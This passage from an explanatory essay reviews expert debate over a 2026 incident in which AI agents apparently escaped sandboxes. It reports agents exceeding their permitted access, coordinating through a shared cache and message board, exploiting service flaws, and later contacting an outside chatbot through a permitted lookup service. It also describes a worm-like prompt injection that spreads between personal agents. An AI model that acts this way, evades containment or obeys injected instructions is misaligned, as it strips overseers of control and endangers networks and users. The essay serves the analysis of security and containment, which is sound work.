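After the incident, experts disagreed about whether it was mainly a failure of security or a failure to train well-behaved models. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up the dispute two months later in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He describes his role as mostly refereeing other people's arguments.

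His account of the incident gives plenty of support to the view that security was the problem. OpenAI's staff ignored the message board in May and acted in July only after the agents' traffic had crashed the package service. They then rebuilt the service without fixing a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks. In a blunter comment from July, which Willison quotes, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek said he believed that even a freely available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could escape in this way and attack most networks. On this view, the incident surprised only people who had assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were secure.

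The best argument for this side is that every step had an ordinary cause. The agents needed a writable shared service, a login that didn't distinguish between them, a connection from that service to the internet, and responders who let them continue. Without the shared service, there would have been no message board on it, whatever the agents wanted. The incident therefore provides little evidence about how well a properly isolated sandbox would contain agents.

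However, the agents also found flaws in the package service that its developer didn't know about, so installing every available update would not have been enough. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

Green raises a more fundamental difficulty in a passage quoted by Willison. The agents were in separate sandboxes, but they changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared cache. Green points out that email, Slack and shared documents could carry such instructions between people's personal agents. A message that takes over one agent and makes it send the message on would then spread like a computer worm. Each agent could stay inside its sandbox throughout, because its owner wants it to read and send messages.

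A worm needs both a channel and agents that obey instructions in the messages they read. Designs such as CaMeL are meant to prevent that obedience by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. This is a good but limited defense of sandboxing, because it relies on a protection inside the agent rather than on the sandbox around it.

Much of the disagreement may come from people having different kinds of agents in mind. A company testing a model's hacking skills can cut off the network entirely, but a personal assistant needs the network for tasks like answering email. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic thinks that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but that the potential damage grows as people give agents more access. Sandboxing mainly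 limits the damage, so it offers less protection when agents need broad access to do their work.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between security experts and AI safety researchers, who mostly saw the incidents as a crisis in alignment. The security industry has begun to consider protections beyond the traditional sandbox. Sabin (2026), in *Forget the sandbox*, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who wants systems with "limits we can test, and actions we can always contain".

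Both sides can cite a later case. According to Green, OpenAI caught an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot through the system for looking up website names. This was in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent had found yet another permitted service that led outside. This time OpenAI paused further training of its newest internal model.
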